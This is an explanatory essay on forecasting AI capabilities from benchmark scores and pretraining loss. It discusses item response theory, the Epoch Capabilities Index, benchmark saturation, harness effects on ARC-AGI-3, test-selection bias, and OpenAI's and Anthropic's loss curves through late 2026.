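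Repeated attempts can reveal progress that a score from single attempts would miss. On an item seven units above its capability, a model succeeds about once in 1,100 attempts. If it improves by one unit, it succeeds about once in 400. Its single-attempt score stays near zero, but its chance of at least one success in a thousand attempts rises from 60% to 92%. This works only if a checker can reliably recognise a correct attempt and the successes aren't lucky guesses.

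### The Epoch Capabilities Index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses item response theory to compare models from different years. Few benchmarks can measure both old and new models, because old benchmarks are too easy for new models and new benchmarks are too hard for old ones. The paper therefore links benchmarks through models tested on several of them, as in the example of models A and B. It uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

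The team treats each benchmark as a single large item with its own difficulty and slope, and finds the values that best reproduce the scores. The scores alone don't determine the scale, because adding 5 to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling all of them and halving every slope. To set the scale, the team gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4's capability was 1.60 and GPT-5's was 2.65.

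Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes a continuously updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index has no maximum and is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026.

In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same difficulty (145.4) but different slopes. Raising a model's score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. The highest index score rose by 24 points in the 15 months between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2. At that rate, models would go from 20% to 80% in about eight months on ARC-AGI and nearly two years on WeirdML.

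WeirdML's tasks may vary more in difficulty, or success on each task may rise more gradually. The index can't show which, because it uses average scores instead of results on individual questions. Ho and colleagues used averages because only averages are available for many benchmarks. As a result, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in the index without adding information.

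Scores near the ends of the scale cause other problems. When hardly any model does well on a new benchmark, most of the data come from the flat bottom of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think their method then overestimates the benchmark's difficulty. At the top, the current version changes any score of 100% to 99.9%, because its statistical model can't handle perfect scores. Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the results. On a logistic curve, 99% and 99.9% are as far apart as 50% and 91%, so a tiny change near the top can imply a large difference in capability.

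The spacing of the scale also depends on the assumption that every benchmark has a logistic curve. Epoch AI intends a rise from 100 to 110 to be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but someone could stretch the upper half of the scale, change the curves to match, and predict exactly the same scores. The models would stay in the same order, but a straight trend over time would bend, so a forecaster shouldn't treat a straight line on the index as a law of progress.

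### Difficulty for people and for models

The most serious objection to these measurements is that difficulty may not be a single scale. Most people find ARC-AGI's puzzles easy and do about as well as chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many models have done poorly on ARC-AGI and well on GPQA. Under item response theory, if all items have the same slope, the same items must be hardest for every test-taker, but no single order of difficulty can fit both people and these models.

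Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured the disagreement in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They used the results of more than 4,000 models on each of six benchmarks to estimate how difficult every question was for models, then compared these estimates with signs of difficulty for people, such as school grade, answer length and number of reasoning steps. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two orders are identical, and 0 that they are unrelated. Most of the correlations were weak or absent. The highest was 0.56, for answer length in MATH, a set of competition problems. In the harder exam MMLU-Pro, the correlation with answer length was −0.28, so questions with longer answers tended to be slightly easier for models.

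The number of reasoning steps was no better at predicting difficulty, with a correlation of 0.49 in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and −0.08 in MATH.

This evidence probably exaggerates how much models and people disagree about difficulty. Answer length is a crude measure of how hard people find a question, and the questions in one benchmark tend to be similarly hard. Models and people would surely agree more about a collection that ranged from primary-school sums to research mathematics. Wrong answer keys also lower the correlation by making easy questions look hard for models. When *RIDE* (2025) used human difficulty ratings for competition mathematics, models were less accurate on problems rated harder, though the rank correlation of −0.52 is still far from complete agreement.

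The order of difficulty is much more consistent between models. Kordi and colleagues divided each benchmark's questions into ten groups by estimated difficulty, then tested the Qwen3 models, which had not been used to make the estimates. Accuracy fell consistently from the easiest group to the hardest. Ranking tasks by past models' results can therefore help predict how new models will perform, at least if the new models learn in a similar way. Forecasters can be misled about which task models will manage next if they rank tasks by human effort, such as the time a skilled person needs.

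In the same experiments, Kordi and colleagues trained seven models on one difficulty group at a time. The models improved most on groups next to the one they trained on and less on more distant groups, where training sometimes made them worse. Training on easy tasks may therefore do little to improve a model on hard ones in the same domain. However, these were short additional training runs on small models, and the gains from large-scale training may carry over better across difficulty levels.

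### How much one factor explains

Models that score higher on one benchmark tend to score higher on others, which would be unlikely if they had many unrelated abilities. Researchers often measure this pattern with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) found that this sum accounts for nearly 80% of the variation, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which used five benchmarks, found 90%. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which used more recent benchmarks, found only about half.

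*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that the method wrongly treats all variation as shared, including differences that come from a benchmark's wording or answer format. Factor analysis allows for such differences, and a single factor still explained 75% of the variation when *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied it to 156 models and ten benchmarks. The common factor is therefore not just a product of the simpler method.

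Much of the disagreement between these percentages may come from how much the models differ from one another. Suppose each benchmark score is the sum of a general ability and a separate ability with a standard deviation of 1. If the models span many years and their general ability has a standard deviation of 3, general ability accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. Among close rivals whose general ability has a standard deviation of 1, it accounts for only half. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its finding that the typical rank correlation between two benchmarks is 0.73, because models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test.

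A single index is therefore much more useful for comparing a model with its predecessors than with its current competitors. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index but estimates capability from the benchmarks of one domain. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. On the general index at the time, Astra led by 166 to 164.

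Epoch AI found a second component in the variation that the first leaves out. Models score high on it if they are good at long tasks with software tools and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models dominated the top of that ranking, so Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness". The component was only borderline statistically significant, but it matches Anthropic's known emphasis on coding.

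A large common factor can arise in two ways, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, one underlying ability improves performance on everything. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores look much the same either way. The difference matters for scaling because, in the contingent case, progress in one domain helps the others little, so developers must pay for each improvement separately.

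The specialisation of Claude models and developers' spending on training material for particular industries are both weak evidence for the contingent case. A better test would use tasks unlike anything in the training data and check whether the models with the highest general scores also did best on them. But outsiders rarely know what a model has trained on, so they can't easily tell which tasks are new to it.

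## Telling a saturated benchmark from a saturated capability

A benchmark score can stop rising while models keep improving at the skill it is supposed to measure. A forecaster should check for five simpler causes before concluding that the skill has stopped improving.

| Possible cause | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Chance floor | Scores are close to what guessing would earn | Use easier questions, or ones nobody can guess |
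| Error ceiling | The best models miss the same questions | Ask experts whether those questions and their official answers are sound |
| No hard items | The best models get nearly everything right | Set harder questions on the same subject |
| Test setup | Scores change with the memory, tools or time allowed | Run the same model in several setups |
| Old models | The newest model on the chart is a year or more old | Test current models |

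It makes sense to look up the models' release dates first, since this takes a minute and may settle the question. If current models still score the same after all five checks, they have probably stopped improving at the task, though a new training method could change that.

### Measuring saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compares 60 widely used text benchmarks on 14 properties, such as age, size and who wrote the questions. It calls a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are too close to tell apart and near the highest score the test allows. If the scores are just as close but well below that maximum, it calls the benchmark stagnated.

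Their saturation index compares the best score, s1, with the fifth best, s5. On a test with n questions, they estimate the uncertainty of the gap between the two as

SE = √[(s1(1 − s1) + s5(1 − s5)) / √n].

R is the gap divided by SE, and the index is e^(−R²). The index equals 1 when the top five models have the same score and approaches 0 as their scores spread out. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the top five scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, a gap of five problems. SE is 0.034, so R is 0.30 and the index is 0.92.

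Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high saturation. That number depends heavily on one choice in the formula. They divided by √n instead of the textbook n to stop a few enormous benchmarks from distorting the results. With n, the index for MATH-500 would be only 0.14. When they tried n, only 18% of the benchmarks kept the same saturation level, out of five, although the ranking hardly changed. The study is therefore better evidence for how benchmarks rank by saturation than for how many are saturated.

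The index also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation, because it treats the best score so far as the highest possible one. A high index shows that the top models are tied, but not why. LiveBench, a regularly updated collection of questions, had an index of 0.99 even though its top models scored only about 79%.

Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. The share was 42.9% among those released in the previous two years and 54.5% among those more than five years old. This difference is not statistically significant, but age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation when the team analysed all the properties together. Part of the link with size is automatic, because the formula for the index includes the number of questions. A benchmark's index would fall from 0.9 to 0.35 if it had a hundred times as many questions and the same scores.

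Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age. Hiding the test questions made no measurable difference to saturation. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers can optimise for a familiar type of question without seeing the actual questions. This explanation is plausible, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If half of all benchmarks are saturated, four private ones would all be unsaturated by chance one time in sixteen, so even that result would have been weak evidence that secrecy helps.

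### A plateau below chance

*Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (Marín, 2025) reports a plateau that looks like strong evidence against scaling. Autoregressive models write one token at a time, as most chatbots do. Marín gave 250 multiple-choice mathematics questions from MMLU to two families of open models, OPT and Pythia. The largest OPT model tested had 30 billion parameters, 240 times as many as the smallest, yet scores stayed between 19% and 20% at every size, below the 25% expected from guessing. As model size increased, the loss on these questions fell from 3.1 to 2.1, and accuracy in arithmetic rose from 2.4% to 31%.

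Marín concluded that scaling these models past one or two billion parameters would improve performance little on what the paper calls knowledge-intensive tasks. The paper does not establish whether the cause was the general design or something particular to the two families.

Near the chance floor, a test can barely register improvement. With four options, the logistic curve for an item becomes

0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(−k(x − d))).

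If the slope k is 1, a model six units below the difficulty has an expected score of 25.2%, and a model four units below it has 26.3%. The standard error of a score on 250 questions is about 2.7 points, so the improvement would be too small to detect. The larger models did better on the arithmetic test, which had almost no floor because a model can rarely guess a multi-digit answer.

Scores below 25% can have ordinary explanations. Someone guessing at random on 250 questions will score 20% or less about one time in 25. The models also answered the same questions, so their low scores are not independent. Marín attributes the scores to a systematic bias towards wrong answers, but a preference for one letter would be enough to produce them. If that letter were correct on only 20% of the questions, every model that always chose it would score 20%.

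The loss may have fallen simply because the larger models were learning the format of the test, so the fall doesn't show that they were learning mathematics or becoming more confident in wrong answers. If Marín measured the loss on the answer letter, a loss of 3.1 means that a model typically gave the right letter a probability of about 4.5%, and a loss of 2.1 means about 12%. A model could reach a lower loss, 1.39, without any mathematics by giving each of the four answer letters a probability of 25%.

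Some of the samples were also very small. In another experiment in the same paper, two unmodified OPT models scored 50% and 44% on MMLU questions. All the MMLU scores in that experiment are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests it used about 16 questions.

Later models do far better on this kind of question. MATH-500 is a reasonable comparison, and a demanding one because its problems come from competitions and are not multiple choice. Akhtar and colleagues list an early score of 6.9% for GPT-2 and scores of 98% to 99% for five models from 2025. Two of the five, the open models DeepSeek R1 and GLM-4.5, also write one token at a time, so writing this way did not impose the ceiling.

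Marín's paper came out in October 2025, but it acknowledges that its experiments date from January 2024, when OPT and Pythia were already one to two years old. The models' age was a reason to treat the plateau with caution. Even so, the later scores don't prove that a larger OPT model would have improved past the plateau. The newer models also had more training text and extensive reinforcement learning, either of which could have made the difference. Marín may well be right that adding parameters alone was not worthwhile for these two families.

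### One model with two scores

The ARC-AGI series shows how much a test's setup can matter. The researcher François Chollet introduced it in 2019 to test whether a system can work out unfamiliar rules. The first two versions use visual puzzles. In the third, a model explores small games without being told the rules or the goal.

*ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025), by Chollet and colleagues, reports o3's score on the second version of ARC-AGI. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reported the first scores on the third version in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) and the September results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the foundation's November results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

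| Date | Test | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | o3 | 3% | |
| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Leading models | Under 1% | |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

In the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted setup also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. GPT-6 Astra's run also cost less in the adapted setup, about $19,000 compared with $26,000 in the standard one.

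The same test was saturated in the adapted setup but not in the standard one. When ARC Prize raised GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from medium to the maximum, its score in the standard setup rose from 38.6% to 62.7%. In the adapted setup, it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at every effort level from medium upwards, which left almost no room for improvement.

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits the near-perfect result to the harness, the software around the model. The harness does account for most of the difference between the two scores, but it gave the model access to its own earlier reasoning, not to any solutions. A person would also play worse if they forgot everything except a few notes after each move. The adapted score fairly measures what the model can do with a good memory, while the standard score also depends on how well it takes notes.

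Mixing setups can badly distort a forecast. Comparing September's standard score with November's adapted score would show a gain of 37 points in two months. Within a single setup, the gain was 7.6 points or 0.1 points, depending on which setup is used. The standard score has not reached a ceiling, since Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

Much weaker hardware can also produce high scores if the surrounding software is good. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry built around an open-source model, with no internet access. On ARC-AGI-3, the entry ran for nine hours on a single graphics processor and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. It tested guesses about each game in short bursts of moves and saved confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files. Frieder's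 questions differed from those in the table, so the scores are not directly comparable. Still, a forecaster who tested the model without such software might have greatly underestimated what it could do.

### What harder questions and stricter scoring reveal

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems, is an example of a test that has run out of hard items. Its hardest level, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on it. By September 2026, AI systems had solved every Tier 4 problem at least once, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to 量子位's Chinese news report *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

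The same model, GPT-6 Astra, solved two of 68 problems (3%) on a harder test, Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*. Four other models solved none. The problems were chosen for their interest and difficulty from 652 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, on a budget of $300 per problem.

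A model could improve a lot without much change in either score, because Tier 4 has almost no room left for improvement and the next Erdős problem may be far beyond the model's present ability. The combined score could stay near 50% while the model got better at problems of intermediate difficulty, as with the imaginary benchmark that has half its items at difficulty 0 and half at 20. The highest possible score on the Erdős problems is also unknown, because nobody had solved them when the test was made, so a low score there will be hard to interpret for a while.

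Humanity's Last Exam is less saturated. In the data Akhtar and colleagues collected, its top five models were 11.4 points apart and its index was 0.22, one of the lower values. The audit of its physics questions showed that faulty questions and grading had hidden much of what models could do, so its scores may level off early. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed Claude Fable 5.2 ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on a related test, HLE-Diamond. A ranking alone doesn't show whether the gap between them is larger than the noise.

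Stricter scoring can make an easy test informative again. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 prompts so simple that a leading model's failure on any of them would be surprising. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on single attempts. When they had to answer consistently across repeated attempts and closely related prompts, their average fell to 85.8%, and the best and worst of the five were about 12 points apart. Most of the wrong answers involved visual perception. The models have little left to gain on single attempts, but someone who needs them to be right every time would still notice further improvement.

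### Why scores on new tests rise so fast

Test makers usually want questions that current models fail, since a test that every model passes is no use for comparing them. ARC Prize says it aims to measure the remaining gap between AI and human abilities, and writes that "our benchmarks must advance with them". Choosing questions this way is sensible, but it makes progress look faster than it is.

Suppose a test maker drafts 1,000 questions. The best current model has a 90% chance of correctly answering each question in one half and a 10% chance for each question in the other. The test maker runs the model once and keeps only the questions it fails, which will be about 50 of the easier ones and 450 of the harder ones. The model's recorded score on this new test is zero. If it takes the test again, it will score about 18%, because it failed some of the questions by chance.

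Now suppose a better model has a 50% chance of answering each harder question correctly. On the logistic curve with equal slopes, its chance on each easier one is nearly 99%. The comparison below shows its scores and the original model's.

| Questions | Original model, first run | Original model, second run | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 drafts | 50% | 50% | 74% |
| The 500 it failed | 0% | 18% | 55% |

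The same improvement appears as 24 points on the full set and 55 on the selected one. Luck accounts for 18 of the 31 extra points. The other 13 arise because the test maker removed most of the questions on which the model had little room to improve.

But selection can't raise scores from near zero to near 100% unless models improve. In the example, the original model would still score about 18% however often it took the test. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% in March to 62.7% in September, even without the adapted setup, which is strong evidence that models became much better at such games. If tests keep saturating one after another, capability is unlikely to have stopped growing.

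GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI result is weaker evidence about how fast models are improving in general, because developers may have trained their models on similar games and the skill may not carry over to other work. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the result impressive but expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. Some evidence supports this. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, including the two models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

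Combining many tests, as that index does, reduces the distortion. The index also still separates models after individual tests saturate. In September, Lee put the third-placed model four points behind the leader. But the index depends on which benchmarks people choose to build.

Test makers could measure the effect of selection by keeping a random sample of their draft questions, including ones that current models already answer correctly, and reporting each new model's score on both the sample and the selected questions. In the example, the score on the random sample would rise from 50% to 74%, which is a much better guide to progress across the subject than the rise from zero to 55% on the selected questions.

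## Predicting task performance from smaller models and from loss

Forecasters can predict the next model's score on a task by extrapolating from smaller models' scores on the same task, or by predicting the model's loss from a scaling law and converting that loss into a score. An early attempt at the first method found no pattern to extrapolate, and the second has worked well in some cases and badly in others.

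### The 2022 correlations

The LessWrong exchange that produced the grid of bounded and infinite tasks began with a set of correlations. In *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, Vance took published scores for three families of models, Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM, on several dozen tasks. For each task, Vance compared the gains from two successive steps up in model quality, such as from PaLM's 8-billion-parameter version to its 62-billion version, and from there to its 540-billion version. If some tasks are easier for models to learn, the tasks that improved most in the first step should also have improved a lot in the second.

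The first gain hardly predicted the second. For PaLM, the first gain accounted for 4% of the variation in the second (R² = 0.04), and the other comparisons were similar.

Noise alone can't explain this, because it would have made the correlation negative. A lucky score for the middle model makes the first gain look bigger and the second look smaller. Suppose each score has a random error with variance σ², and each task improves at its own steady rate, which varies between tasks with variance τ². The correlation between the two gains is then

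r = (τ² − σ²) / (τ² + 2σ²).

r is −0.5 if tasks don't differ, 0 when the two variances are equal, and 0.75 when τ² is ten times σ². Vance simulated 60 tasks with various amounts of noise and thought it unlikely that the two effects would cancel every time. But a correlation measured on 60 tasks has a standard error of about 0.13, so a true value within 0.26 of zero is hard to tell from zero. Any τ² between about 0.4 and 2 times σ² gives such a value. Several of Vance's comparisons also shared tasks or models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent comparisons would be.

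### Fast rises at unpredictable sizes

Other users argued that S-shaped curves would produce the same result. One of them put each task in one of three states at each model size: performing poorly, improving fast, or levelled off. Three sizes then allow ten sequences of states, and the two gains should correlate in only the four where the middle model is improving fast. If the rise is quick compared with the gap between models, no task will be improving fast at two consecutive sizes, which eliminates three of the four. The gaps were wide (Gopher's went from 7 billion to 280 billion parameters, a factor of 40). The remaining sequences mostly imply no correlation, so the user expected an overall correlation near zero, as Vance had found.

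Counting sequences is not the same as calculating a correlation across tasks, though. Suppose every task jumps from 0% to 100% in a single step. A task that jumped in the first step can't jump again in the second. If a share p of the tasks jump in the first step and a share q in the second,

r = −√(pq / ((1 − p)(1 − q))).

If a third of the tasks jump in each step, the correlation r is −0.5, the same as for pure noise, and if a tenth do, it is −0.11. Fast rises therefore give a correlation near zero only if few tasks rise in any one step, or if slower tasks offset the negative correlation. Another commenter noticed this effect but came to doubt the argument while writing it down.

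If tasks follow logistic curves that differ in steepness, their gains in log-odds at different steps in capability should correlate positively across tasks, which Vance could also test. The log-odds of a score p are ln(p / (1 − p)). For a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, they equal k(x − d), where k is the steepness, x is the capability and d is the difficulty. Going from capability x1 to x2 adds k(x2 − x1), which doesn't depend on difficulty. A task with a steeper curve therefore gains more log-odds at every step, whether its score is just starting to rise or is already near the ceiling.

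Vance converted the Gopher scores to log-odds and still found zero correlation. For MMLU, where guessing earns 25%, Vance first subtracted 14%, the lowest score of any model on any task, but this didn't change the result. Another user rescaled the PaLM scores to run from 13% to 95%, which improved the predictions slightly, but still found the correlations "confusingly low".

These tests are evidence against the simplest version of the reply, in which every task follows a clean logistic curve up to 100%, but they are only weak evidence against the general idea because the scores were so noisy. Many MMLU tasks have only about 100 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 7. One commenter tried to predict the largest model's accuracy on each MMLU task from the accuracies of three smaller models and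 explained 8% of the variation. The smaller models had scored at about chance level, as the commenter later realised, so no transformation of their scores could reveal a trend.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, made a more basic objection. The scores on all 62 tasks come from the same few training runs, so a comparison between one pair of models is a single observation, not 62. If a run happened to go badly, that would affect every task at once. Splitting the tasks into individual questions would produce thousands of data points but would not add any models. Gwern recommended plotting many models over several orders of magnitude instead.

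Gwern was right about this. In the 2022 data, one gain on a task is a poor guide to the next, so extrapolating from two points is unreliable. But three models give only two gains per task, which is too few to show that task performance is unpredictable in general.

### Forecasts from many small models

OpenAI had much better data when it trained GPT-4. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted the model's final loss on its own code, which it had kept out of the training text. It fitted the formula

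L(C) = aC^b + c

to smaller models trained in the same way. C is the computation used in training, b is negative, and c is the irreducible loss. None of these models used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the run began, and it was very accurate.

The company also predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. Within a group, the average of −ln(pass rate) fell as a power of the computation used in training. Extending this trend to a thousand times more computation predicted GPT-4's results well for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

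The method works only if small models sometimes solve the problem. A pass rate of zero has no logarithm, so the formula can't be fitted to tasks that no small model can do, which are often the tasks forecasters care about most. Even a clear trend can reverse. On a test called hindsight neglect, models judge whether a bet was wise given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse on this test than smaller ones, but GPT-4 did very well.

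In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested whether loss predicts abilities better than model size does. They trained models of various sizes on different amounts of the same text. Models with the same loss did about equally well on the tests, whether they were small with a lot of training or large with less. On some of the harder tests, including MMLU and a set of school arithmetic problems, scores stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then started to rise.

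That supports using loss as a common scale for models trained on the same text, but a forecaster can't use it to predict where the next threshold is. Du and colleagues found the 2.2 threshold by observing models cross it, and it applies only to their text and tokenizer.

A multiple-choice score also depends on how a model divides probability among the wrong answers, which loss does not measure. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.3, for a penalty of 1.20. It chooses correctly if it gives the three wrong answers 0.25, 0.25 and 0.2, but wrongly if it gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, and the penalty is the same in both cases. To predict the score, a forecaster would also have to know how the probabilities of the wrong answers change.

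*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing results for 46 tasks to check how often task performance can be predicted from loss. Performance scaled predictably on 18 of them (39%). On the others, it jumped suddenly, got worse, went up and down, or showed no clear trend. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment, such as using different text to measure the loss, could change the pattern completely.

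A study from Apple in December 2025 was more optimistic. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues skip the loss and predict accuracy directly from computation. With a fixed number of training tokens per parameter, they found that

−ln(accuracy) = A / C^α

fits several popular benchmarks well. The formula resembles the one OpenAI used for HumanEval. If a model scores 50% and α is 0.1, ten times as much computation raises the score to about 58%, and another factor of ten to about 65%.

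Krajewski and colleagues report smaller errors with this formula than with the usual two-step method, which predicts loss from computation and then accuracy from loss, because errors in the first step carry over into the second. The resulting error in predicted accuracy can be large. Suppose accuracy is a logistic function of loss, and its log-odds rise by one for every 0.05 drop in loss. A forecaster who predicts a loss 0.05 too high could then predict 50% accuracy for a model that scores 73%.

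The two studies are compatible. Lourie and colleagues covered a broad mix of tasks, many of them hard for the models tested, while the Apple team kept the training recipe fixed and used benchmarks on which scores improve smoothly. The Apple formula has no ceiling below 100%, so it must eventually predict scores that are too high on a test such as MMLU, which contains faulty questions. The largest models in the Apple study had 17 billion parameters and at most 350 billion training tokens. Training at that size takes about 3.6 × 10^22 operations, and the trillion-parameter model in the earlier scaling table would take more than 3,000 times as many.

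### OpenAI's loss since GPT-3.5

Until November 2026, outsiders had almost no data on the loss of leading models. OpenAI's chief scientist then released some, going back to GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most methods in modern AI use the intelligence that comes from training a good compressor, or equivalently a good predictor, on a very large amount of text. If a model gives a token a probability of p, a compressor can store that token in −log2(p) bits, so better prediction produces smaller files.

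Pachocki measured loss on a fixed set of OpenAI's internal code. OpenAI has long preferred such private data because, as the software company Weights & Biases explains, questions from public tests often appear in models' training data.

The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 by the time OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematics problems. The drop from 0.91 to 0.76 is a drop from 1.31 to 1.10 bits per token, so the later model would compress the same code into a file about a sixth smaller than GPT-4 would. The typical probability of the correct next token rose from 40% to 47%. The difference in ability would be hard to predict from these numbers alone, since GPT-4 struggled with competition mathematics and the later model does research.

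The loss fell very unevenly. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differed little, and that the loss started to improve again with GPT-5.3. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

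The factor of seven is rough because the fit uses only about a dozen models to determine four parameters: two slopes, a starting level and the date of the break. Other ways of fitting the trend give factors from four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The earlier slope also combines a steep drop and a long flat stretch. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 lowered the loss by about 0.08, as much as a slope of 0.022 per year would in three and a half years.

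### Explanations for the faster fall

Part of the pattern could come from the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that its set of held-out code is small. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new method splits the same file into 10% fewer tokens and the model predicts the file equally well, the loss per token rises by 11%, because the same total loss is divided among fewer tokens. Without a correction, such a change could hide progress and make a curve look flat. But it could affect only comparisons between models from before and after the change, and the steep fall came almost two years later.

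Ord also objected that recent models train on more code, which would help them on a test made of code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured the loss of 19 open-weight models on web text, code and miscellaneous material that was newer than any of their training data. The three losses correlated strongly, so a greater emphasis on code is unlikely to explain most of the fall, unless OpenAI's models differ from open ones in this respect.

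Better training text is another possible explanation. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of the public methods and public text collections of different years. They found that from 2019 to 2025, better text reduced the computation needed for a given test result by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. They used at most 10^19 operations per model and fairly easy tests, so these factors may not hold for the largest models. Still, the study shows how loss can fall quickly without a matching rise in computation, because a scaling law describes one combination of training text and methods, and a better combination shifts the whole curve.

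The simplest explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, replies to METR that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company solved its pretraining problems, applied two years of accumulated ideas, and then used computing power that it previously couldn't use well. gw calls this explanation "the null hypothesis to beat" but doesn't claim to know that it is true.

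The account is plausible, and a forecaster can test it. If the fall since February 2026 is mostly catching up on a backlog, it will slow when the backlog runs out, so the average since GPT-4, about 0.04 a year, is a better guide to the future than 0.156. Starting from 0.76, the loss a year later would be about 0.72 at the slower rate and 0.60 at the faster one. A lasting acceleration, for example because AI systems now do much of the research, would produce a loss closer to 0.60. Even then, the faster rate couldn't last five years, because it would bring the loss to zero, which is below any irreducible loss.

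Anthropic's loss curve gives some support to the idea of a backlog. After Anthropic published the curve on 4 December, METR added that this loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, one reason METR gives for the difference is that Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was fairly flat. If Anthropic had fallen less far behind its own trend, it would have had less to catch up on.

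### Equal loss, unequal ability

Anthropic's curve appeared in a reply to a proposal by Pachocki, who wants AI companies to agree on common limits, based partly on loss, and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent improvement.

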